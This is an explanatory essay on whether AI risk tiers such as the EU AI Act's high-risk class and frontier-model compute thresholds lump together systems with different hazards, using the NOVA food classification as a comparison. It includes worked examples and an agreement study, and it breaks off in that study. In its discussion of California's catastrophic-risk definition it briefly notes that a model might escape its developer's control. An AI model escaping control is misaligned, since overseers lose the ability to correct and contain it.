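# Do AI risk categories group together systems with very different hazards?

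## NOVA's food groups and the risk labels used for AI

A risk tier is a class of artificial intelligence (AI) systems or models that are all subject to the same duties. Legislatures draw up most of the well-known tiers, and some AI companies have their own. The European Union has a tier of "high-risk" AI systems, and California, New York and Illinois have a tier of "frontier models". With tiers, regulators don't have to judge every product from scratch, and companies know in advance which rules they will have to follow. But systems or models in the same tier can differ greatly in the harm they might do, and then the same duties may be too light for some and pointless for others. Nutrition scientists have argued for more than a decade over whether the "ultra-processed" group in NOVA, a classification of foods, has the same fault. They have gathered far more evidence about that group than anyone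 has yet gathered about AI tiers, so it is a useful comparison.

### NOVA and its fourth group

Carlos Monteiro and other researchers at the University of São Paulo first published NOVA (the name is not an acronym) in 2010. They had been studying surveys of what Brazilian households bought between 1987 and 2009. Purchases of rice, beans, meat, milk, oil, sugar and salt had fallen, while purchases of soft drinks, sausages, ready meals and biscuits had risen. The researchers took the fall in sugar and salt purchases as a sign that people were cooking less, although the usual advice on nutrients would count it as an improvement. They decided to sort foods by what industry had done to them and why.

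Monteiro, Cannon and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed foods*, describe NOVA's four food groups. Group 1 holds unprocessed and minimally processed foods, such as pasteurised milk. These may be heated, dried, ground or frozen, but have no added salt, sugar or fat. Group 2 holds the ingredients people cook with, such as plant oil. Group 3 holds processed foods, such as cheese, which manufacturers make by adding salt, sugar or oil to a Group 1 food and preserving or fermenting it. Group 4 holds ultra-processed foods. To make these, manufacturers split crops and carcasses into starches, sugars, oils and proteins, chemically modify some of them, and combine them into products that contain little whole food. Examples include fizzy drinks, instant soup, margarine, chicken nuggets and most packaged bread.

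Manufacturers do not have to print their processes on the packet, so shoppers and researchers have to infer them from the list of ingredients. One marker ingredient is enough to classify a food as ultra-processed (Group 4). It can be a substance that home cooks rarely or never use, such as high-fructose corn syrup or hydrolysed protein, or a "cosmetic" additive, such as a flavouring, colour, emulsifier or sweetener. A factory loaf of flour, water, salt and yeast is therefore processed, but adding an emulsifier makes it ultra-processed. Plain corn flakes are in Group 1, but adding sugar moves them to Group 3, and adding a colour moves them to Group 4. Monteiro and colleagues also count isolated fibre as a marker, so adding it to bread puts the loaf in the same group as cola.

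Critics have cases like that in mind. TABLE's *What is ultra-processed food* (2021), an explainer on the debate, reports their view that the concept is imprecise and groups foods with different nutritional characteristics. Defenders mostly accept that the category is mixed. Neha Khandpur, a nutrition researcher at Wageningen University and a co-author of the 2019 guide, did so in an interview with the EWUU Institute for Preventive Health, *The validity and utility of Nova and the concept of ultra-processed foods*. Khandpur replied that many other dietary exposures are just as mixed, and that the category is justified by its "ability to consistently predict health harms at the dietary level". That is a claim about people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food, whereas the critics are talking about single products. Both can be right, because eating a lot from a group may predict illness even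 if some foods in the group are harmless. However, a tax or a warning label applies to one product at a time, as do the duties in an AI law.

### The EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others (such as telling people they are talking to a machine) and leaves the rest alone. Springlex's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, an annotated version of the text, shows that the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A hazard is a way in which a system can cause harm. For example, a program that marks exams could give a good answer a low mark, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how serious the consequences are. Systems that pose equal risks can therefore have unrelated hazards, and sharing a hazard doesn't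 make their risks similar.

An AI system can be classed as "high-risk" without anyone estimating the probability and severity of harm from that system. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes into the class, and both depend on what a system is for.

Article 6(1) covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Annex I of the Act lists these laws. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device, so whether it is high-risk under this article depends on whether device law requires an outside check or lets the maker certify it alone.

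In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the old definition of "safety component" risked making the high-risk class broader than the Act's risk-based approach justified. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, performance or service efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, a program that decides whether the doors may open would be in the high-risk class, but one that learns which floors are busy to shorten the wait would not.

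Article 6(2) covers uses that appear in Annex III. They fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a use on that area's exhaustive list. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, states that purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Having a person check the output does not exempt a system. The draft treats software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic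 flow. Some conditions are unrelated to the software. A safety component in a water network counts only if the member state has identified the supplier as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same sensor can be high-risk in one town and not in another.

Article 6(3) then lets some of the Annex III systems back out. A provider can claim the exemption if its system does any one of these things:

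- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as oddities in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for a later assessment, for example by indexing files.

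The idea behind all four conditions is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. Providers judge this themselves, and must document their judgement and register the system. The Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly, but its draft also rules out any separate test of whether the system poses a significant risk. Meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains. However, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour.

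As a rule, everything in the class then has to meet the same requirements, which fill Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The provider must:

- run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use (Article 9)
- train and test it on data of adequate quality, and examine the data for bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation (Article 11)
- make the system keep logs (Article 12)
- give clear instructions to the organisations that use it (Article 13)
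- design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14)
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

Aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery are exceptions, because the requirements apply to their manufacturers through each sector's own safety law. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify where it can reduce duties that another product law already covers equally well.

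These duties do not bind anyone yet. Technical standards came late, and the amendment postponed the dates. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It will therefore be at least another year before anyone can observe what the high-risk class achieves with its duties in force.

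### Four members of one class

Annex III puts the following four uses in the same class. The table adds an obvious way for each to go wrong.

| Use | Harm | How it could come about | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring exams | A student gets too low a grade and loses a university place | The program marks down a correct answer in an unusual form | One student per error, and a re-mark can often put it right |
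| Scoring a person's credit | The person cannot borrow, or pays more | Past lending data carry old discrimination into new scores | One household per error, though a bias can hit a whole group |
| Assessing people at a border | A state turns away or detains someone who needed protection | The officer trusts a score that rests on thin data | Few people per error, but the harm can be grave and permanent |
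| Monitoring pressure in a drinking-water network | People fall ill | The sensor misses a fall in pressure, and dirty water seeps into the pipes | Possibly thousands of people at once |

Three of these systems assess people. The pressure sensor does not, and several of the shared requirements seem odd when applied to it. Examining data for bias is central to a credit scorer, since a lender can easily end up refusing one ethnic group more often than another, but water pressure readings don't describe people. Human oversight at a border means an officer with the time and authority to disagree with the system's output, while in a control room it may mean an operator who has a minute to react to an alarm. The conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption make sense for software that helps somebody decide about an applicant, but it is hard to say what "a previously completed human activity" would be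 for a sensor in a pipe.

Article 9 of the Act reasonably addresses part of this objection. It requires each provider to identify and deal with the foreseeable risks of its own system, so a water company and a bank that follow the same article should end up with quite different safeguards. But the class imposes the same procedure on every provider, and the same burden, even when a system could do little harm.

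### Labels for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by use. The Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whose uses are too varied to specify in advance. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) describes the resulting Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

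The upper tier for models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51 a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act adds a presumption. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This total is the model's training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore comes out just over the line:

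6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

A developer can rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier. The Commission can also place a model in the tier on its own initiative, regardless of training compute, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. Developers in the tier must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Unlike the high-risk duties, these have applied since 2 August 2025.

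California's law sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Under the definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same figure. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore in the EU's upper tier but in no tier under California's law. California also has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal, so a model above the threshold is a frontier model even if its capabilities are weak.

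The strictest American duties also depend on revenue. They apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. California requires these companies to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because revenue is a property of the company rather than the model, a start-up and a giant that trained identical models would have different obligations despite the identical hazards. One argument for this difference is that a small firm may be unable to afford the paperwork, but that does not make its model any safer.

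The Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature asked it to check them against the scientific literature and to consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. NOVA's ingredient test is similarly practical because anyone with the packet can apply it, although people may still disagree about the answer. Both approaches use a marker that is easy to check in place of something harder to see, and how closely training compute tracks danger has to be measured.

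### Uses and models

"High-risk" describes a use, while "frontier" and "systemic-risk" describe models regardless of how they are used, so a system can have one kind of label or both. The water-pressure sensor is high-risk even if it runs on a tiny model that comes nowhere near 10^25 operations. A chatbot built on one of the world's largest models is not high-risk if its provider intends it for drafting emails. If a bank builds a credit scorer on that same large model, both kinds of label apply, so the model's developer has the duties for the model and the scorer's provider has the duties for the use.

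NOVA is more like the model labels than like the EU's high-risk class. It classifies a food by how it was made, as a compute threshold classifies a model by how it was trained. A cola gets the same classification whether a person drinks one a month or five a day. The EU's high-risk class depends on what a system is for and hardly at all on how it was developed, so evidence for or against NOVA bears less directly on it.

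### Three meanings of "lumping together"

People who complain that a category lumps different things together may mean that its members do different kinds of harm. There is no natural unit for adding an unfair grade to a case of food poisoning from tap water, so it is difficult to say whether the high-risk class as a whole does more damage than the systems outside it. The comparison is easier for NOVA, because its researchers can at least count deaths and compare people who eat more of Group 4 with people who eat less.

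It can also mean that the members do different *amounts* of harm. Critics of NOVA usually object that cola and fibre-enriched bread share a group although cola is much worse for people. Critics of AI law similarly object that the rules for a risk class are too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Members of a group can differ in the kind of harm they do without differing in the amount, and vice versa. For example, two credit-scoring systems threaten the same kind of harm, but one used across half a continent could do much more of it than one used by a village bank.

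It can also mean that the harm comes about through different *mechanisms*, the causal paths from a property of the system to the damage. Suppose two credit scorers wrongly refuse the same number of people. One learned from the records of a lender that discriminated, and the other misreads scanned payslips. The harm is the same in kind and amount, but cleaning up the lending records would do nothing for the second scorer. California's law combines different mechanisms in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition sets one threshold, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, and lists several ways a model could cause that harm. A model might give someone expert help in making a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control. Screening customers could help against the first but would do little against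 the second, which doesn't require a malicious customer.

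## Theory: when a mixed category is a fault

A category can be useful even if its members do different kinds and amounts of harm, by different mechanisms. Its usefulness depends on its purpose, and it can be good enough for one and bad for another. Researchers may want to use it to predict harm. Regulators may want to use it to decide which systems to examine more closely, or which companies should have extra duties. A government may want to print it on products to inform the public.

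### Eight invented systems

Suppose eight AI systems are on sale, four in a high-risk tier and four in a low-risk tier. Suppose also that someone can measure all the harm they do in a single unit, which is a large assumption. The systems in the high tier have expected harms of 1, 1, 9 and 9 units per year, and those in the low tier have expected harms of 0, 0, 2 and 2.

The high tier averages 5 and the low tier averages 1, so the label does help to predict harm. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shows how much it helps. The mean of all eight systems is 3, and the total variance is:

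(4 + 4 + 36 + 36 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 12.5

Each tier's mean is 2 away from the overall mean, so 2² = 4 of the variance lies between the tiers. The other 8.5 lies within them. The label therefore explains 4 / 12.5, or 32 percent, of the variation in harm. High-tier systems are five times as harmful on average, but half of them are less harmful than half of the low tier. If someone draws one system at random from each tier, the low-tier system is more harmful a quarter of the time.

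An inspector could use this label to find both dangerous systems by visiting only the high tier, with two wasted visits. For an inspector, a dangerous system in the low tier would be a much worse flaw than two harmless ones in the high tier, because nobody would inspect it. The same label is poor information for buyers. A school choosing between a high-tier system with a harm of 1 and a low-tier system with a harm of 2 would probably pick the more harmful one, because people tend to read a product's label as a description of that product.

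Now suppose that the label decides who has a duty. The duty costs 2 units per system each year and halves the system's harm.

| Who has the duty | Harm prevented | Cost of the duty | Cost of sorting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight systems | 12 | 16 | 0 | −4 |
| The whole high tier | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| The two worst systems, if sorting is free | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The two worst systems, if sorting costs 1 for each high-tier system | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

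Splitting the high tier gains 5 units before assessment is counted, compared with 2 for the crude tier. Finding the two worst systems requires assessing all four, so if each assessment reduces the gain by c units, splitting gains 5 − 4c. This is more than 2 only when c is below 0.75. If c is 1, for example, splitting gains 1 unit, which is less than the crude tier gains.

The assessments also have to be right. If they exempt one of the dangerous systems by mistake and put the duty on one of the harmless ones, the gain is only 1 even when the assessments are free.

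A large spread of harm is also not enough to justify splitting a tier. If the harms in the high tier were 5, 5, 15 and 15, their variance would rise from 16 to 25. But the duty is worth its cost for any system with a harm above 4, so all four should now have it. Exempting the two milder systems would reduce the gain from 12 to 11, even if sorting were free. For the purpose of setting duties, a mixed tier is a fault when the duty is worth its cost for some members but not others, and someone can tell the two groups apart cheaply.

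### Rules that fit badly

The crude tier treats two harmless systems as dangerous because most of the harm comes from systems that share their label. All rules do something similar. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalisations that are likely to fit some cases badly. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to let only responsible people drive, and it uses age as a rough substitute for responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it bars careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it allows reckless adults to drive.

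Officials could look past the age limit in every case and ask whether the person would drive responsibly. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. In rule-based decision-making, officials treat the generalisation as "entrenched", meaning that it gives them a reason to act even where it produces the wrong result. Real legal systems lie between these extremes. Schauer adds that large categories are more likely than small ones to be over- and under-inclusive, so a class as broad as the EU's high-risk systems probably contains misfits. To show that the class is a mistake, critics who find a misfit must also show that someone could correct the misfits without causing worse problems, which for Schauer is largely a question about who should have the power to decide.

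Narrowing a rule can seem more acceptable than widening it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule narrows the rule if it admits a well-behaved guide dog, and few people would mind. It widens the rule if it uses it to turn away a bear. Schauer observes that officials seem to assert less authority when they narrow a rule, though he warns that this depends on which official errors one fears more.

The AI Act makes it much easier to narrow the high-risk category than to widen it. Providers can claim the Article 6(3) exemption on their own judgement. Cabral explains in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that the Commission can add a use to Annex III by a fast procedure, but only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as something already on the list. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation.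 As an example of how long that can take, Cabral mentions a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half to pass.

A provider cannot claim the exemption by arguing directly from the purpose of the rule. The exemption depends on four fixed conditions and never covers a system that profiles people, however harmless, so it is itself entrenched in Schauer's sense.

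### Paying for precision

The break-even price of 0.75 is an example of a general argument in the economics of law. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, a survey of that field, Kaplow (1997) calls a law more precise if it distinguishes more kinds of behaviour. Precise laws cost governments more to write and enforce, and companies more to understand, but they can produce better behaviour. A single fine for every pollutant, based on their average harm, is too low to deter the worst polluters and so high that it discourages some fairly harmless activities. According to Kaplow, precision is worth more when harm varies more and when information costs less.

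Fines can rise smoothly with harm, so any variation in harm is a reason to adjust them. The duties of a risk tier are closer to a fixed package. That is why there was less reason to split the tier of 5, 5, 15 and 15 than the original one, even though it had more variation.

It also matters who has to gather the information. Kaplow uses the example of complicated rules about which roads hazardous loads may use. Most drivers never carry such loads and can ignore the rules, while the hauliers who do will learn them because they have a lot to gain. Detailed rules can therefore be worthwhile even when they are expensive to learn, and high total spending on compliance does not prove that they are too detailed. The argument is weaker when the state has to tell the cases apart, because it then spends money on many cases where the answer does not change anyone's behaviour.

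Self-reporting moves the cost of getting the facts from the state to the company, which makes sense if the company can get them more cheaply. Article 6(3) relies on this advantage. The provider of an exam-scoring program already knows what its program does, while a regulator would have to find out. But Kaplow notes that some companies will then collect information only to decide how best to report their conduct, without changing it.

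Critics of broad tiers often recommend judging each system on its facts, but a legislature could also write a more detailed list. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice of how detailed the law should be. A rule gets its content in advance, like a list of substances that no factory may release into a river. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether the substance a factory released was "hazardous". Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Either can be crude or detailed, so evidence that Annex III is too crude does not by itself support replacing it with a case-by-case test.

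The AI Act uses both rules and standards. Annex III is a rule that determines who has the duties. Article 9 contains a standard, because the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and the Act gives no figure for that level.

### What risk matrices lose

Companies and governments often sort hazards with a risk matrix, a table that converts a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as "low" or "medium". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10 percent. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls "range compression". The invented high tier has this fault because it puts harms of 1 and 9 under one label.

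A matrix can even rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is "medium" if one of its two ratings is high and "low" if neither is.

| | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| Hazard B | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

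B is the larger risk but gets the lower rating. In both rows, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that total, every one rated "medium" is a smaller risk than every one rated "low", so a regulator who trusted the ratings would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox shows that decisions can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI hazards may well follow this pattern. Wrong exam marks are probably common and usually fixable, whereas contaminated drinking water is rare and can kill.

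Cox's results apply more directly to a provider that uses a matrix for its Article 9 risk assessment than to Annex III. Legislators did not produce Annex III by filling in a matrix, so the results do not show that the list ranks uses wrongly. Cox also found that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, so two providers with identical systems could reach different conclusions about what they need to fix.

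### Objections to the EU's tiers

Some legal scholars agree that duties should match risk but argue that the AI Act does not match them. One of their objections is that the Act fixes its categories in advance. A tool that finds duplicate school applications can start in the high-risk class because of where a school uses it, and its provider then has to document why it should be taken out. Patient-care software that does not legally count as a medical device can fall outside the class, even if many patients depend on it.

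The evidence behind the categories is also thin. Article 7 of the Act lists criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but neither the Act nor the documents published with it explain how those criteria led to the original areas. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then negotiated further changes to the list with little explanation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), which is more sympathetic to the Act, also reports that the EU has never presented a specific method for calculating the risks.

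The third complaint is that the Act covers harms but largely leaves out benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefit to patients outweighs it. Suppose an opaque neural network finds more tumours than a program whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Device law provides a way to weigh the extra detections against the opacity, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, benefits are only one of many factors.

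Gasiola and colleagues disagree that the Act leaves benefits out, and point to its exceptions. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. They take this as a sign that legislators weighed the harm against the purpose. This is a fair reply for uses as a whole, but the legislators weighed each use once, for all systems that share it. The maker of an unusually beneficial system still has no clear opportunity to have that balance reconsidered for that system.

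*AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, is mainly about the size of the risk. Working from a 2023 draft of the Act, they argued that classifying systems by broad fields of use leads to wrong estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is. The risk depends on the source of danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what protection they already have. These factors also interact. Unrepresentative data may do more damage in a model that has fitted its training examples too closely, and a wrong diagnosis is worse for a patient if outdated liability law leaves nobody clearly responsible. Two exam-scoring programs with the same error rate can therefore pose quite different risks if one school re-marks papers on request and the other does not. Novelli and colleagues would classify systems by realistic scenarios of use instead.

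The final Act partly addresses their objection, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that play only a minor role in a decision. But its conditions concern the task the software performs, not how vulnerable the affected people are or whether a mistake can be corrected.

### Replies in defence of broad tiers

A list gives companies legal certainty. The maker of a credit scorer can see that its product is in Annex III. Cabral doubts that this advantage is as large as it looks. A company may spend years developing a product for an area that is not on the list, and legislators may then add new duties shortly after it goes on sale, as they did for general-purpose models while the Act was under negotiation. Cabral would have providers test the risk of their own systems, with a presumption that the uses now in Annex III are high-risk. A company could then run the test early and plan for the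 result. That seems right for products unlike anything on the list. For a credit scorer, the list gives more certainty, because a company that runs its own test cannot be sure that a regulator will later agree.

Broad tiers are also cheap to apply, and the invented example shows that the cost of assessments can quickly cancel the benefit of a finer division. Novelli and colleagues recognise several strengths in the risk-based approach, including clear priorities and costs that work rather like a tax on the harm a company does to others. However, such a tax should rise with the harm. It does rise from one tier to the next, but the fixed part of the burden is the same for everyone within a tier.

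Precaution gives another reason for putting duties on a mixed group. Suppose nobody can tell which of the four high-tier systems are dangerous. Each then has an expected harm of 5, and the duty is worth imposing when expected harm is above 4, so it makes sense to impose it on all four until someone finds out more. This argument doesn't require any special fear of disaster, but it is stronger for people who worry most about rare and irreversible harms, because by the time there is good evidence about such harms it may be too late to prevent them. The same reasoning would count against the duty if the tier's average harm were 3, so regulators who rely on precaution still need some idea of the average.

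The best reply is that the duties themselves can vary. Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the rules in Article 10 on training data apply only to systems that learn from data. In the invented example, suppose that complying costs 0.5 for each harmless system and 2 for each dangerous one. The duty then costs 5 in total and prevents 10 units of harm, for a gain of 5, the same as with perfect, free sorting.

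Flexible duties still require each provider to assess its own system to know how much to do. They also help only with systems that are inside the class. The Act does not require the provider of a dangerous system in the low tier to carry out the Article 9 assessment that would reveal the danger. Varying the duties can therefore deal with much of the over-inclusion but none of the under-inclusion.

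### Harms without a common unit

The example works only if every harm can be measured in one unit. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and nobody yet has an accepted way to measure harms to all three that way. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act's definition of risk leaves probability, severity and the way the two combine open to several interpretations.

Severity is the hardest part to measure. Money works as a measure of property damage, but not of a loss of free expression or damage to democracy. Harm to privacy may leave no visible trace, and people can disagree about how serious it is. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission said it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes award money for such harms. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded a man 400 euros because the Commission had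 unlawfully transferred his personal data outside the EU. But one award does not establish how to compare the severity of a data protection breach with that of a physical injury.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead. Courts already do something like this when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case, and a ranking could emerge from many such decisions. A coarse scale, from low to very high, could supplement that ranking.

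Ranking the harms is not enough to settle whether a tier is too mixed. If each 9 in the eight invented systems is replaced with a 3, the order of the harms stays the same, but the label explains 20 percent of the variance instead of 32, and the duty is no longer worth its cost for any of the systems. To decide about duties, a regulator therefore needs to know roughly *how much* worse one harm is than another. Researchers may be able to find this out for injuries or financial losses, but they would have to make a value judgement before they could compare a wrongly refused asylum claim with a wrongly refused loan.

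Probability is also a problem because it depends on what counts as an event. If a recruitment program unfairly rejects one applicant in 10,000, the probability of harm per application is 0.01 percent. But if the program handles 200,000 applications a year, it will harm about 20 people, and the probability that it harms at least one person that year is close to 100 percent. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up over many posts.

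Even with agreed numbers, there are different ways to combine them. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. A catastrophe with a tiny probability can get a low score under this formula. Gasiola and colleagues think that the Act instead takes a "severity-first" approach, in which legislators first picked out the uses that could do severe harm, and probability comes in later, for example when a provider claims an exemption. Screening for probability first would produce a different high-risk class, because regulators would drop rare but severe harms before considering their severity.

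Because risk can be interpreted in several ways, a provider that assesses its own system can choose whichever meaning keeps it out of the high-risk class. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The recruitment company could report the probability of harm per application rather than per year. It could also collect very little data about what happens to rejected applicants, then estimate the probability from the cases of harm it has observed. If it has observed none, it would estimate the probability, and therefore the risk, as zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would make it harder to present only the most favorable one.

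This argument rests on incentives, and there is no record yet of how providers behave once the high-risk duties apply. It still counts against Cabral's proposal, because a general risk test would give providers more to interpret than a list does. If providers in the invented example claim exemptions for the two harmless systems and one of the dangerous ones, the gain from splitting the tier falls from 5 to 2.5. Splitting then beats the crude tier only if each assessment costs less than 0.125, a sixth of the earlier limit.

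### Where the comparison with food breaks down

NOVA's defenders base their case on whole diets, and a category can predict harm more easily for diets than for single foods, because people eat many foods over many years. Suppose the eight numbers measured the harm from one portion of each of eight foods. Half of a group of people eat only from the high tier and half only from the low tier, each picking foods at random. After 100 portions, the differences between foods within a tier have mostly averaged out. The variance in people's average harm per portion is 0.085 within the tiers, compared with 8.5 for single foods, while the variance between the tiers is still 4. The tier label therefore accounts for about 98 percent of the variance between people, up from 32 percent of the variance between foods.

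In practice, people eat from both tiers, and someone who has the same fizzy drink every day gets no averaging across different drinks.

The averaging does not apply to a single AI system. Its harms can add up, as they do for the recruitment program, but using one system a million times does not average its harm with that of other systems. A job-seeker assessed by fifty different programs is in a position more like an eater's, but the provider of a harmless program does not benefit from its tier being dangerous on average. Evidence that high-risk systems do more harm as a group would therefore support having such a class, but would not show that every member should have the same duties.

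A risk tier can also change the harm it is supposed to predict. If the duty in the example applies to the whole high tier and works as intended, harm there falls to 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The tier's average drops from 5 to 2.5, and the label now explains only 18 percent of the variation. A researcher who saw only those later figures might conclude the tier had been badly drawn, when the duty had worked. Putting a food in NOVA's fourth group does not by itself change its ingredients, although a tax or warning label based on the group might persuade the maker to change the recipe.

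## Agreement studies: do different people classify the same item alike?

The eight invented systems came with their tiers already assigned. In practice somebody has to assign them, and two people may decide differently. Reliability is how consistently different people, or the same person twice, put the same item in the same category. If two companies sell identical exam-scoring programs and only one concludes that its program is high-risk, only that company takes on the high-risk duties, for no good reason. Poor reliability also makes research harder, because two teams that study "high-risk systems" may be counting different systems.

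### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but it can give too good an impression. Two people who call almost everything low-risk will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the systems. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which removes the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

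Suppose two raters sort 100 AI systems, and each calls 30 of them high-risk. They agree on 80 systems: 20 that both call high-risk and 60 that neither does. If they had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "high-risk" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the systems and "not high-risk" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 58 percent, and:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

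A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels can sound generous when legal duties are at stake. The two raters in the example have "moderate" agreement, but they agree on only 20 of the 40 systems that at least one of them calls high-risk.

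Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If each rater called only 10 of the 100 systems high-risk and they still agreed on 80, no system would get the high-risk label from both raters, and kappa would be −0.11. Comparing kappas from studies that used different mixes of items is therefore risky.

### French specialists and NOVA

Braesco, Souchon and colleagues (2022), in *Ultra-processed foods: how functional is the NOVA system?*, asked French nutrition researchers, food technologists, doctors, dietitians and food industry product developers to sort foods into NOVA's four groups. Each specialist read a description of NOVA translated from its creators' articles, then classified one or two lists of foods online. The first list had 120 packaged foods with their ingredients (40 fresh dairy products, 40 breads and 40 mixed dishes). The second had 111 generic foods, such as "apple" and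 "soda", without ingredients. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who skipped foods or got more than one of five easy test foods wrong, which left 159 specialists for the first list and 177 for the second.

Kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.32 for the packaged foods and 0.34 for the generic ones. The specialists were unanimous about three packaged foods and one generic food. One stray answer out of 159 is enough to break unanimity, but for a quarter of the foods on each list, the specialists' choices were widely spread. Their profession made little difference, and fewer than 10 percent reported low confidence in their answers.

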